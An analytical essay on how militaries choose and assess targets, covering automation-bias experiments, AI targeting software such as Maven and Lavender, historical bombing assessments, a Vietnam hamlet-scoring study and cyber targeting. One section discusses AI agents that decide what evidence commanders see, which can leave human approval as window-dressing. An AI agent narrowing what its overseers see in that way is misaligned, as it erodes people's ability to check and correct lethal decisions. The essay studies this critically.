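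Some evidence from 2003 suggests that a cautious colleague can prevent accidents. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied how the air operations centre for the invasion of Iraq handled targets that appeared at short notice. Royal Air Force officers led some shifts and worked under tighter rules than the Americans. In Fyfe's account, reported in Artificial Bureaucracy, American leaders pressed ahead while the British went back over risks and benefits before approving a strike. Fyfe called this "a very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace. British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

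Fyfe was well placed to see this because he had worked in the centre as a senior offensive duty officer, according to Barnes & Noble's description of the study. He was therefore also judging his own colleagues. His comparison cannot separate the effect of the officers' temperament from that of their stricter rules. A slower shift may also have had fewer accidents because it approved fewer strikes. If one strike in 100 causes an accident, a shift that approves 50 has a 61 per cent chance of having no accidents, while a shift that approves 100 has a 37 per cent chance. To show that the British were safer per strike, one would need the number of strikes on each shift. One would also need to know how many real targets escaped during the extra checks.

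Artificial Bureaucracy goes further, arguing that the delay itself caught mistakes and that Maven's designers removed it as a defect. The essay quotes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, who admires bee swarms because the scouts' information reaches the hive without weekly reports or meetings. The essay argues that those meetings gave people a chance to notice when a case no longer fitted its category. This is persuasive for fixed buildings, where a day's delay does little harm, but less so for mobile launchers, which can move in that time. Meetings can also focus on the wrong question, as NATO's did over Kosovo when reviewers asked whether a target was acceptable and forgot to ask whether it was useful.

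Maven could make it easier to object, because a lawyer or an intelligence officer in another building can open the same file. But people who start from the same map and ranking will have fewer grounds to disagree than two staffs that studied the evidence separately.

### Who answers for the choice

Wartime commanders did not always answer for their choices. Harris kept bombing cities after June 1943, although the Allies had agreed on a plan to attack fighter production and ball bearings. Rostow writes that the Air Ministry "failed notably" to make RAF Bomber Command follow it. But everyone knew whose policy this was, and critics knew who had written each plan and therefore whom to argue with.

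Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting in 2003, recommended the 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed a leader. Two weeks after the invasion he left to join Human Rights Watch, and in Iraq he stood in the crater of a strike he had planned. He could connect that crater with his own decision, which would be much harder for an officer who approves dozens of names a day from a machine's list.

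Some of the most important choices about a machine-made target list are made before any officer sees a name. According to the reporting that Sylvia discusses, Israeli commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander, and needed permission from above to exceed the limit. Whoever set those numbers had largely decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable before anyone knew which house was involved. Sylvia suspects that legal advisers may then have only ticked yes or no on a strike. He concludes that people alone are to blame for failures in targeting, whatever tools they used.

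The people to blame for a strike may not be the ones who approved it. One person sets the cutoff score, another sets the limit on civilian deaths, and a third demands a certain number of targets. An officer then has 20 seconds to approve the strike. Investigators who start with that officer are starting with the person who had the least influence on the result.

### Experiments on automation bias

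Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives an example of too much trust from 2003, when faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting an identification by the ship's combat system that Kahn and colleagues describe as correct. Researchers call this kind of distrust algorithm aversion.

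Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so it is now useful mainly as a starting point for later work. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random and which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer.

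People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after an algorithm's advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. The pattern is plausible, but the figures include people who corrected a wrong answer as well as people who abandoned a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often that reliance led to mistakes.

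Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 officer cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
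|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably does not explain all of it. But the cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when people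 had more experience of AI.

The last row probably overstates how strongly both groups distrusted AI. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the participant's first answer would already have matched the correct advice, leaving nothing to change.

The result for cadets is encouraging about training, but it applies only partly to officers who review a target list. The cadets could see the shape of a wing, whereas an officer given a name by Lavender cannot see whether the man is a fighter. The cadets also made ten decisions, with no commander waiting for more. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but if headquarters has overstated how well it tested a system, the same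 habit will lead well-trained officers to trust it too much.

The experiment also left out mistakes of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Some staff reportedly made this mistake before the strike on the school in Minab, when they expected Maven to flag old information. The experiment's results also don't apply when an army orders its officers to adopt a list. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault then lies with senior commanders, not with the judgment of the person at the screen.

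More accurate software may make review harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a survey of earlier research in which people made more mistakes of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 a day sees a wrong one every two working days on average. If the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the reviewer sees one every 20 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for that long. The more accurate software is still worth having because it makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them.

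### Agents that decide what people see

An agent is a language model that can plan its own steps and use tools to carry them out. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that people lose control of targeting when agents combine intelligence from many sources. Suppose a commander says one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks an agent to find out which. The agent decides which cameras to use, which of two conflicting reports to believe, when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person for help. Developers can write a rule about when it must ask, but the agent still has to interpret that rule.

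Davidovic argues that human judgment must at least be part of the explanation of why one target was hit and not another, and that the explanation usually lies in which information somebody selected and how they interpreted it. On this view, if an AI agent did both, a person who approves the result has contributed very little to the outcome.

Davidovic argues that final human approval of a strike can be "little more than window-dressing", and gives the example of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Davidovic thinks an AI agent would work too fast for people to supervise it directly, so the supervision would need another AI system. People would then be judging whether that system was working properly instead of judging the evidence about the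 target. Davidovic also considers the judgment people exercise when they design and test an agent too remote to explain a particular strike.

The prosecutor example is a good argument against relying on a signature, but it is less clear that agents create a new problem. Commanders have always depended on what their staff chose to show them. Eisenhower really did choose between oil and railway yards, but the omission of a plan for bridges explains much of the outcome. Davidovic could answer that people had decided to leave the plan out, so human judgment still explained the result. Others could also ask those people why they had left it out, and the economists could take the idea to another office.

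The value of human review depends largely on whether the reviewer can recover what the agent discarded. If the agent keeps the conflicting report, a reviewer with an hour to read it can still change the outcome, but one with 72 seconds will probably read only the summary.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. There is no public evidence, for instance, that a language-model agent runs Lattice, a system from the defence company Anduril that combines sensor data into one view. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The argument applies less to software that only labels vehicles in an image, because a person can look at the image and disagree with the label.

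### What analysts do with the time they save

The best defence of targeting software is that it frees people to think. Drew Cukor estimated that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data, which is a waste of skilled people. The amount of data also makes some automation unavoidable. CSIS cites an executive at the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Without software, most of those images would go unseen, so nobody could judge what they show.

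Analysts and planners could use the time saved to make better decisions. Sylvia describes how an analyst might compare results from separate programs for recognising faces, voices and vehicles to see whether they agree about a target. Planners could compare the likely harm to civilians from different bombs at different times of day, and cancel the strike if every option was bad.

But armies can also use the time that software saves to process more targets with fewer people. If software reversed Cukor's proportions, analysts would spend 97 per cent of their time on analysis and 3 per cent on collecting data, and each would have about 32 times as long to think. But the army's exercises compared about 20 people using Maven with a cell of more than 2,000 in 2003. Three per cent of 2,000 people is the equivalent of 60 full-time analysts, and 97 per cent of 20 people is about 19. Even in this favourable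 case, the total time for thought would fall by about two-thirds. Cukor was giving a rough impression, and the 2,000 included many support staff, so the real figures could be better or worse. Still, the calculation shows that software can save a lot of work and leave less time to think about each target.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Confirming this would require knowing how long officers spent examining each target before and after they had the software. It would also help to know what share of targets they rejected and why. If 10 per cent of a list is wrong and officers reject only 1 per cent of it, they approve at least nine-tenths of the wrong targets. A high rejection rate would not confirm the claim by itself, because officers might be rejecting valid targets.

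Stronger evidence would come from exercises in which organisers secretly put known mistakes on the list, such as a clinic labelled as military, and count how many the reviewers catch. They could give some teams two minutes per target and others an hour, and have some work without the software's ranking. If teams working at the pace commanders demand caught more of the mistakes with Maven than without it, the defence would be right.

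## Finding out whether the strikes worked

Planted mistakes can show whether reviewers notice a clinic on a target list, but to learn whether destroying the genuine military targets did any good, an air force has to follow the consequences of a strike for weeks or months. The table traces these consequences for a railway bridge that planners want to destroy so that an army runs short of shells.

| Question | Main evidence | When the answer usually comes |
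|---|---|---|
| Did the bomb hit the bridge? | Video from the aircraft or weapon | Minutes |
| Can trains still cross? | Photographs taken afterwards | Hours or days |
| Do fewer shells reach the front? | Traffic counts, prisoners, intercepted messages | Weeks |
| Did the shortage change the fighting? | Enemy records and interviews | Often after the war |

The first two answers come quickly enough for a daily report, but the last two matter more. Even damage is hard to judge from the air. During the Second World War, the British had a section called RE8 that worked almost entirely on damage assessment, and by mid-1943 Americans had joined it. Its analysts worked from high-altitude photographs, and the Germans tried to mislead them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

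People who choose targets are poor judges of their own success, even when they are honest. They already believe the target matters, so a photograph of a collapsed roof looks to them like confirmation. They often choose how success is measured too, and their reputation may depend on the result.

### The Butt Report

Early in the war, RAF commanders relied largely on crews' own accounts of where they had bombed. The Air Ministry wanted to check these accounts, and by 1941 the RAF was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs were released, according to Fandom's *Butt Report*. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to compare the pictures with the crews' claims. Butt examined 633 photographs from 100 raids in June and July 1941 and submitted his report on 18 August.

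About one in three of the crews that the RAF credited with attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr. On moonless or hazy nights it fell to one in fifteen. Only one in five of all the aircraft sent out got that close. The standard was generous, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles.

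Churchill wrote to Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, that it was "an awful thought" that perhaps three-quarters of the bombs went astray. Portal replied that the weather had been poor and that the photographs covered only about a tenth of the RAF's bombing flights. His objection to the sample was weak, because with 633 photographs a result of one in three has a margin of error of about four percentage points, or somewhat more because crews on the same raid flew in the same weather. The weather was a fairer objection, but the results did not improve much by the next spring. The official Canadian history covers eight raids on Cologne, Dortmund, Hamburg and Essen in April 1942, and photographs from those raids still rarely showed the target.

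Butt could reach such an unwelcome result partly because he didn't work for the RAF and his evidence didn't depend on the crews' memories. But he measured only where the bombers had been, so his figures couldn't show whether the bombs that hit factories had reduced German production.

The RAF could therefore improve its accuracy figures without answering that question. It developed better navigation aids and chose bigger targets. In early 1942 fewer than a quarter of its bombs landed within three miles of the target, and by the end of the war 95 per cent did. The RAF had become much better at hitting towns, but this was no evidence that towns were the right targets. Cherwell had insisted on checking the crews' claims, yet seven months later he had no comparable evidence for his own claim that destroying houses would break German morale.

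### The post-war surveys

Once Germany had lost, the Allies could inspect the factories, read the production records and question the people who had run the war economy. President Roosevelt had ordered an American survey in 1944. Franklin D'Olier, the head of an insurance company, chaired it, and it had a staff of about 300 civilians and 850 officers and enlisted men. The British Bombing Survey Unit was much smaller. Claude Pelly, an RAF officer, led it, and Solly Zuckerman was its scientific adviser.

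The two surveys agreed that attacks on German transport in late 1944 had done enormous damage to the economy. The British survey gave more weight to transport and the American survey to oil, and they also disagreed about Zuckerman's plan to bomb railway yards before the Normandy landings.

Better records could not fully settle whether the attacks on oil or on transport worked better, because the synthetic-fuel plants received their coal by rail. If a fuel plant stopped in November 1944, the cause might have been bombs on the plant or a lack of coal wagons. The answer also depended on what was counted. The attacks on transport would look more impressive judged by freight cars, and the attacks on oil would look more impressive judged by hours of pilot training.

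Zuckerman wrote the British survey's conclusions, so he was also judging his own plan. According to *Asymmetries and the Identification of Legitimate Military Objectives*, his 1978 memoir reprints part of the survey's report to support his position without mentioning that he had written its conclusions. A reader would think an independent body had agreed with him.

Zuckerman may still have been right about transport. One historian who studied the German railway records concluded that attacking transport was the way to win, but not for the reasons its supporters gave at the time. A planner who grades his own plan could easily miss that it worked for reasons other than the ones he gave, because a good result seems to confirm his whole argument.

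The Americans also had a stake in the results. The Army Air Forces hoped to become a separate service, and most of the survey's staff were in uniform. But the survey published findings that embarrassed the bomber force, such as that bombing ball-bearing factories had failed to stop German arms production.

### Counting trucks in Laos

By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping supplies from reaching communist forces in the South. A group of university scientists proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors instead. The part that survived, Igloo White, covered the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how it worked:

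1. Aircraft dropped sensors that picked up sounds or vibrations in the ground. The network had about 20,000 of them.
2. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand.
3. Two IBM computers held the position of every sensor. From the order in which the sensors went off, analysts worked out the speed and direction of a convoy.
4. Strike aircraft flew to the place where the trucks should be, sometimes within five minutes.

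The sensors didn't show the trucks themselves, so crews covered the whole zone with area weapons. Wind, thunder and frogs caused false alarms. The North Vietnamese caused more by driving animals along the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees to fool the chemical sensors.

The US Air Force reported destroying or damaging 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee pointed out that the 1970–71 total was far more than the number of trucks the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Artificial Bureaucracy credits this comparison to the CIA. Most American officials cut the Air Force's claims by about 30 per cent, while the CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency cut them by 75 per cent. For 1970–71, the smaller cut leaves about 14,000 trucks and the larger leaves 5,000.

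The comparison with North Vietnam's trucks is less damning than it sounds. It is between a year's claimed losses and the number of trucks in the country at one time, and North Vietnam kept importing more. The claims also included damaged trucks, which mechanics could repair and aircraft could hit again. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. This doesn't prove the claims, but it makes a wild exaggeration less likely. However, daytime reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks.

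Even an accurate total would not have shown how well Igloo White worked. The Air Force did not publish how many of the trucks its sensors had detected, and the crews of its most effective aircraft against trucks, the AC-130 gunships, mostly found their own targets.

The CIA, the embassy and the Senate staff all supplied evidence contrary to the system's output, so Artificial Bureaucracy goes too far in arguing that this output was the only measure of the system's performance and that no outsider had the standing to challenge it. The campaign continued anyway. Much of the argument was about trucks, although the aim was to prevent a North Vietnamese offensive as American troops withdrew. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded with tanks, some of which had come all the way down the trail undetected. The official Air Force history, *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), concludes that the campaign did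 no more than inconvenience the enemy.

### A security score that influenced where bombs fell

The closest historical test of target selection by algorithm comes from South Vietnam. From 1970 to 1972, American planners used a computed security grade for each hamlet as one of several factors in deciding where to send aircraft. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*, used a quirk in the calculation to measure the bombing's effects.

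The military expected air power to destroy the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Some officials also expected bombing to deter villagers from helping them, which is coercion by punishment. One American leaflet showed a flattened village with the warning "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". Walt Rostow, a former member of the London unit that opposed bombing Berlin, was President Johnson's national security adviser until 1969. He wanted a "ruthless projection to the peasantry" of the government's power.

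The grade came from a calculation with four steps:

1. American advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet.
2. The computer sorted most of the answers into 19 topics. For each topic it began with equal chances that the hamlet belonged to class A (very secure), B, C, D or E (very insecure). It then updated those chances with Bayes's rule, using estimates of how likely each answer would be in each class.
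3. It gave A five points, B four and so on down to one for E, calculated the expected score, and rounded it to a whole number.
4. It combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet.

Suppose a topic had only one question, whether guerrillas had attacked that month, and the answer was no. If the chance of that answer was 90 per cent in an A hamlet, 80 in a B, 50 in a C, 30 in a D and 10 in an E, the expected score would be 3.8, which the computer would round to 4, a grade of B.

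These percentages are invented, but the real ones were not very reliable either. For one topic, they came from a survey of officers, who were told that they would help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

Planners saw only the final grade, which they considered along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. Before 1968 they had to answer a detailed set of questions to assign an aircraft to a mission. The military cut this procedure back so it could assign more missions.

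Rounding the scores created a natural experiment. For example, two hamlets might both score 4.7 on one topic, which the computer rounds to 5. On a second topic, one scores 4.49 and the other 4.50, which the computer rounds to 4 and 5. The first hamlet therefore gets a B and the second an A, although they are almost identical. If the B hamlet then suffers more bombing and its security gets worse, the difference probably comes from the bombing rather than from earlier conditions.

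Nobody had saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from papers at an army base and from data tapes that had survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. They compared about 12,000 hamlets near the cutoffs. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cutoff than in those just above it. The average share was 28 per cent. The two groups had not differed before they received their grades, and they did not differ after a trial in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but planners did not receive them. The grade had no immediate effect on where ground troops went, so the bombing is the most likely cause of what followed.

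The study estimates the effect of bombing by, in essence, dividing the difference in outcomes at the cutoff by the difference in bombing there. The table shows the estimated change when a hamlet goes from no strikes to the average level, which was strikes in 26 per cent of months.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
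| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so the increase did not come only from outside fighters moving in. Bombing near homes appears to have produced more of the insurgents the Americans were trying to defeat.

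It also led to more bombing, because worse security lowered the hamlet's next score and made further strikes more likely. After a hamlet fell just below a cutoff, the share of months with strikes until the Americans withdrew was 4.4 percentage points higher than for hamlets just above it. The difference was 5.4 points in the first quarter, so the effect of arbitrary rounding faded little.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The standard error for guerrilla squads implies a range of roughly 5 to 49 points, and the results for attacks and civic groups fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. American advisers also supplied most of the data and might have had reasons to slant their answers. But separate military records show effects in the same direction, as do opinion surveys, in which people just below the cutoffs reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated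 the police as less effective.

Too few survey answers came from near the cutoffs to show how bombing changed attitudes towards Americans. The evidence on attitudes comes from a separate comparison between a region under the US Marines, who put small units in villages and ran aid projects, and a neighbouring region under the US Army, which relied more on firepower. People in the Marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of hamlets because the regions differed in much more than bombing.

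The main result applies to places that planners bombed because of a low grade. They would have bombed a known headquarters whatever its hamlet's grade, so the study cannot measure what those strikes achieved. Dell and Querubin think their estimates are most relevant when an air force expands its strikes faster than its intelligence. They also cite a study by Jason Lyall in which Chechen villages saw fewer insurgent attacks after Russian artillery shelled them, so the Vietnamese result does not hold in every war. The computer was also a cruder guide than Gospel or Lavender because it graded places rather than picking individual buildings or people.

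### Software that reads its own damage reports

Klare says Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists, which reportedly takes only minutes. But there is no public record of how often commanders in the Iran war used this ability, or of who checked the damage reports first. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack, based on technology it says advanced militaries already use, in which post-strike assessment is the last of six stages. There is also no good public evidence that Maven, Gospel or Lavender learns from the results of its own strikes. The dangers described below are therefore inferences from how such software works and from what happened in Vietnam.

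A program that assesses strikes on targets it chose may confirm its own mistakes. Suppose it identifies 1,000 vehicles as missile launchers, but 200 of them are water tankers. Aircraft attack them all and destroy 95 per cent of each kind. If the same program then examines pictures of the damage, it may report 950 destroyed launchers, a 95 per cent success rate, when the true number is 760.

The mistake could then get into the training data. If developers added the 950 pictures to the program's examples of launchers, one in five of the new examples would be a water tanker. The next version would give tankers higher confidence scores as launchers, and the new reports would seem to show that it had improved. The new examples would also leave out launchers the program had missed and targets officers had rejected, because there would be no strike results for them.

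The error is even harder to find when the targets are people. The American body count in Vietnam included civilians as well as insurgents. In 1970 an internal US Army report found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that the emphasis on body counts led troops to break the rules on when they could fire. If an army assumes that every man it kills was a fighter, its records will show no mistaken targets. Training a program on those records would teach it that the civilians were correct targets.

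The hamlet score produced another kind of loop, which more accurate measurement would not have prevented. The score correctly fell when security worsened, but planners treated a lower grade as a reason for more bombing. A modern program that detects unusual activity could have the same problem. After a strike, neighbours make phone calls, vehicles arrive and people gather to dig. If the program classifies this as enemy activity, the place moves up the next target list. Suppose each strike causes, on average, half a strike in the next round. One strike then leads to two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each strike causes one more, the bombing continues until someone intervenes.

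Automated damage assessment could still be very useful. Software can compare thousands of pictures taken before and after strikes, which might prevent a backlog like the one in Iraq in 2003. It could also count the trucks on a road or the trains that cross a river, which would help answer the third question in the table on the railway bridge. But counting trains requires keeping cameras on the river for weeks after the strike, when commanders may want to use them to find the next target.

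## Choosing targets in cyber operations

An air force can bomb a bridge to stop trains from crossing a river, while a cyber unit can try to get into the computers that run the signals. A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an enemy's systems. For more than twenty years, military writers have applied theories of bombing to such operations. Those theories mostly concern what happens once a target is out of action. But a cyber unit has to get into the target first, and planners may end up choosing a target because they can get into it.

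### How cyber targets differ from bombing targets

In 1944 a bomber force could attack almost any factory within range soon after planners chose it, but cyber units usually need much longer to prepare an attack. The Russian hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had spent at least six months inside the power companies' networks. Planners therefore have to pick many targets before a war, without knowing what the war will be about. On the first day, they can attack only the networks that earlier spying gave them access to.

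Attackers can also lose access before they need it. Suppose a unit has a way into ten substations, and each month there is an independent 5 per cent chance that it loses access to any given one because of a software update or an alert employee. After a year it can still enter 5.4 of the ten on average, and the chance that it can enter all ten is about one in 500. Plans that need every target in a set, as the attack on the Seine bridges did, are therefore hard to carry out. If all ten substations use the same software, a single update could end access to all of them.

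Using a weakness in a cyberattack often reveals it to the defenders, who can then fix it. The Allies could bomb the oil plant at Leuna 22 times, but a cyber unit may get only one attempt with a given method. The damage from cyberattacks is also often temporary. This can help an attacker who wants to restore power after a ceasefire, but the defenders' engineers can usually restore it too.

Cyberattacks can also spread through systems that many organisations share, so unlike a stray bomb, they can do their worst accidental damage on another continent. In June 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukrainian businesses with malicious software called NotPetya. It reached companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took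 data from about 200 of its customers.

### Bombing theory applied to computers

*Strategic Warfare in Cyberspace* (2001), by the US Air Force officer Greg Rattray, is an early book-length comparison of the American effort to build a strategic bomber force with the effort in the 1990s to prepare for attacks on computer networks. In both cases, believers in the new weapon needed to know which targets an enemy depended on and how to assess the damage, but this knowledge lagged behind the technology.

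Anderson (2016), in *Airpower Lessons for an Air Force Cyber-Power Targeting Theory*, proposed a full theory. Anderson, also a US Air Force officer, builds on the industrial web and on the work of John Warden, whose ideas shaped the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Warden pictured an enemy state as five rings, with the leadership in the middle, followed by key processes, infrastructure, the population and the armed forces. Anderson wants cyber forces to be able to attack the most important points in all five rings at once. The method for finding those points goes roughly as follows:

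1. List what the US Air Force must be able to do. Anderson names six roles: control of air, space and cyberspace; intelligence; moving forces quickly around the world; striking anywhere; command and control; and nuclear deterrence.
2. Defend the computer systems that these roles depend on.
3. Assume that an enemy of similar strength depends on similar systems, and treat those as possible targets.
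4. Use spying in peacetime to learn how the enemy's systems connect and where they have choke points.

The third step repeats the mistake of the wartime American planners who used their own economy as a guide to Germany's. Anderson limits the assumption to enemies comparable to the United States, and good intelligence could correct it. But Anderson warns that cyber operations need more intelligence than any other kind of warfare, "with the higher probability of being wrong".

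Anderson does not expect cyber forces to win wars alone, except perhaps in unusual conditions, but is more confident that they matter. The analyst Martin Libicki had written that nobody had yet disproved the "null hypothesis" that cyber power does not matter. Anderson dismisses this as an academic debate, although one of the six requirements in Anderson's own theory is that people test it.

In *Applying Robert A. Pape's Denial Strategy to Computer Warfare* (2016), Sutherland thinks it possible but unlikely that a cyber campaign could succeed by denial, which means making the enemy's military plan unworkable. The attacker has to keep up the pressure until the enemy gives in, and fails if the enemy first fixes the weakness or finds another way to provide the service. Armed forces also tend to have their own backup supplies and first claim on whatever is scarce, so attacks on electricity, fuel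 or traffic control hurt civilians most.

Attackers also have to balance damage against stealth, because a very damaging attack may expose their access and a very stealthy one may leave the victim unsure who attacked and what they want. This is a serious problem for a state trying to coerce another in peacetime, but it matters less in open war, when the victim knows who the enemy is. Sutherland does think cyber units could help a larger campaign by sabotaging a few facilities that make critical military goods.

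Other writers doubt that war is the right comparison. Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that computer attacks rarely cause violence and are better understood as espionage, sabotage and subversion. As Sutherland explains, Rid also places cyber weapons on a scale, from tools that work against almost anything but do little lasting harm, such as flooding a website with traffic, to tools that do great harm but only to the system they were built for. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness add that states tend to hold back, partly because the tools are unpredictable and a victim can reuse them.

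Anderson replies to Rid that espionage and sabotage could lead to war if the United States declared them acts of aggression. That may be true, but it only addresses how a war might start. Rid's argument weakens Anderson's theory more when it comes to how a war ends, because stealing secrets or breaking some machines does not by itself make a government give in.

### Whether cyberattacks break morale

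The case for attacking morale through computers has the same steps as the case for bombing cities, with blackouts and frozen bank accounts in place of bombs. Psychologists and political scientists in Israel have tested the early steps. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that in one experiment, people exposed to a simulated cyberattack had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva than a control group. They also felt less secure and were more likely to fear that another attack was coming. *A cyberterrorism effect?*, by Backhaus, Gross and colleagues, found that stress and anger both rose after exposure to news reports of major attacks on water systems.

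Three studies from 2013 to 2016, with 2,625 participants, used video clips of simulated attacks, some of them deadly. *Cyberterrorism* reports that even attacks that killed nobody could cause stress and anxiety, and that exposure made people more inclined to put security ahead of liberty. Gross, Canetti and Vashdi conclude in *The psychological effects of cyber terrorism* that the effects can rival those of conventional terrorism, depending on who the attackers and victims are.

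These results support the claim that cyberattacks frighten people, but give little support to the claim that frightened people will press their government to make peace. Shandler, Gross, Backhaus and Canetti showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of cyber and conventional attacks on critical infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only deadly ones led to strong demands for military strikes on the attackers, and anger explained the link, according to PoliSciData. Support for government surveillance similarly rises when people die but not after financial or cyber damage, according to the Jerusalem Multidisciplinary College's description of a study by Keren Snider and Daphna Canetti.

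So an attacker who avoids killing anyone may cause worry without much political pressure, while one who kills may create pressure to retaliate. But the participants were reacting to a video or a news story. Their answers are evidence about attitudes, not about how people would behave in the second week of a real blackout.

Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016, and neither moved Ukraine towards accepting Russia's terms. This is weak evidence against the morale theory, because the power was off for only a few hours. Russia's missile and drone attacks since 2022 are a better test. They caused much longer blackouts but did not persuade most Ukrainians to accept Russia's terms.

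### How quickly services came back

According to the critical-node theory, the cyber version of the industrial web, losing a few vital systems will paralyse a country. Whether this happens depends largely on how long those systems stay down. The table gives approximate times for some of the best-known attacks. The first, Stuxnet, was a malicious program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel.

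| Attack | What stopped | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months |
| Three Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours |
| A substation near Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity | About an hour |
| Maersk shipping line, June 2017 (NotPetya) | 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers | About 10 days |
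| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems across Europe | Weeks |
| Kyivstar mobile network, Ukraine, December 2023 | Phone and internet service for about 24 million people | About a week |

Electricity, a favourite target of the industrial-web theorists, came back fastest. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. The attackers had spent at least six months in the networks to cause a blackout of at most six hours, which is more than 700 hours of preparation for each hour of effect. Manual controls, backups and spare equipment cushion the effects of such attacks. A planner who wants a long blackout still needs explosives, because a large transformer wrecked by a missile can take a year or more to replace.

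The longer interruptions came mostly from attacks that destroyed software or equipment on a large scale. Kyivstar lost much of its internal network, but Ukraine's security service said the armed forces were little affected because they used other means of communication. As Sutherland had predicted, the harm fell mainly on civilians, who lost their phone service and, in some places, their air-raid alerts.

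A short interruption can still be very useful if it comes at the right moment. Russia attacked the Viasat network, which Ukrainian forces used, about an hour before its troops crossed into Ukraine. Russia lost much of the benefit within days, when Ukraine received Starlink terminals. The attack also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, which was not a party to the war.

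### Cyber operations in the Iran war

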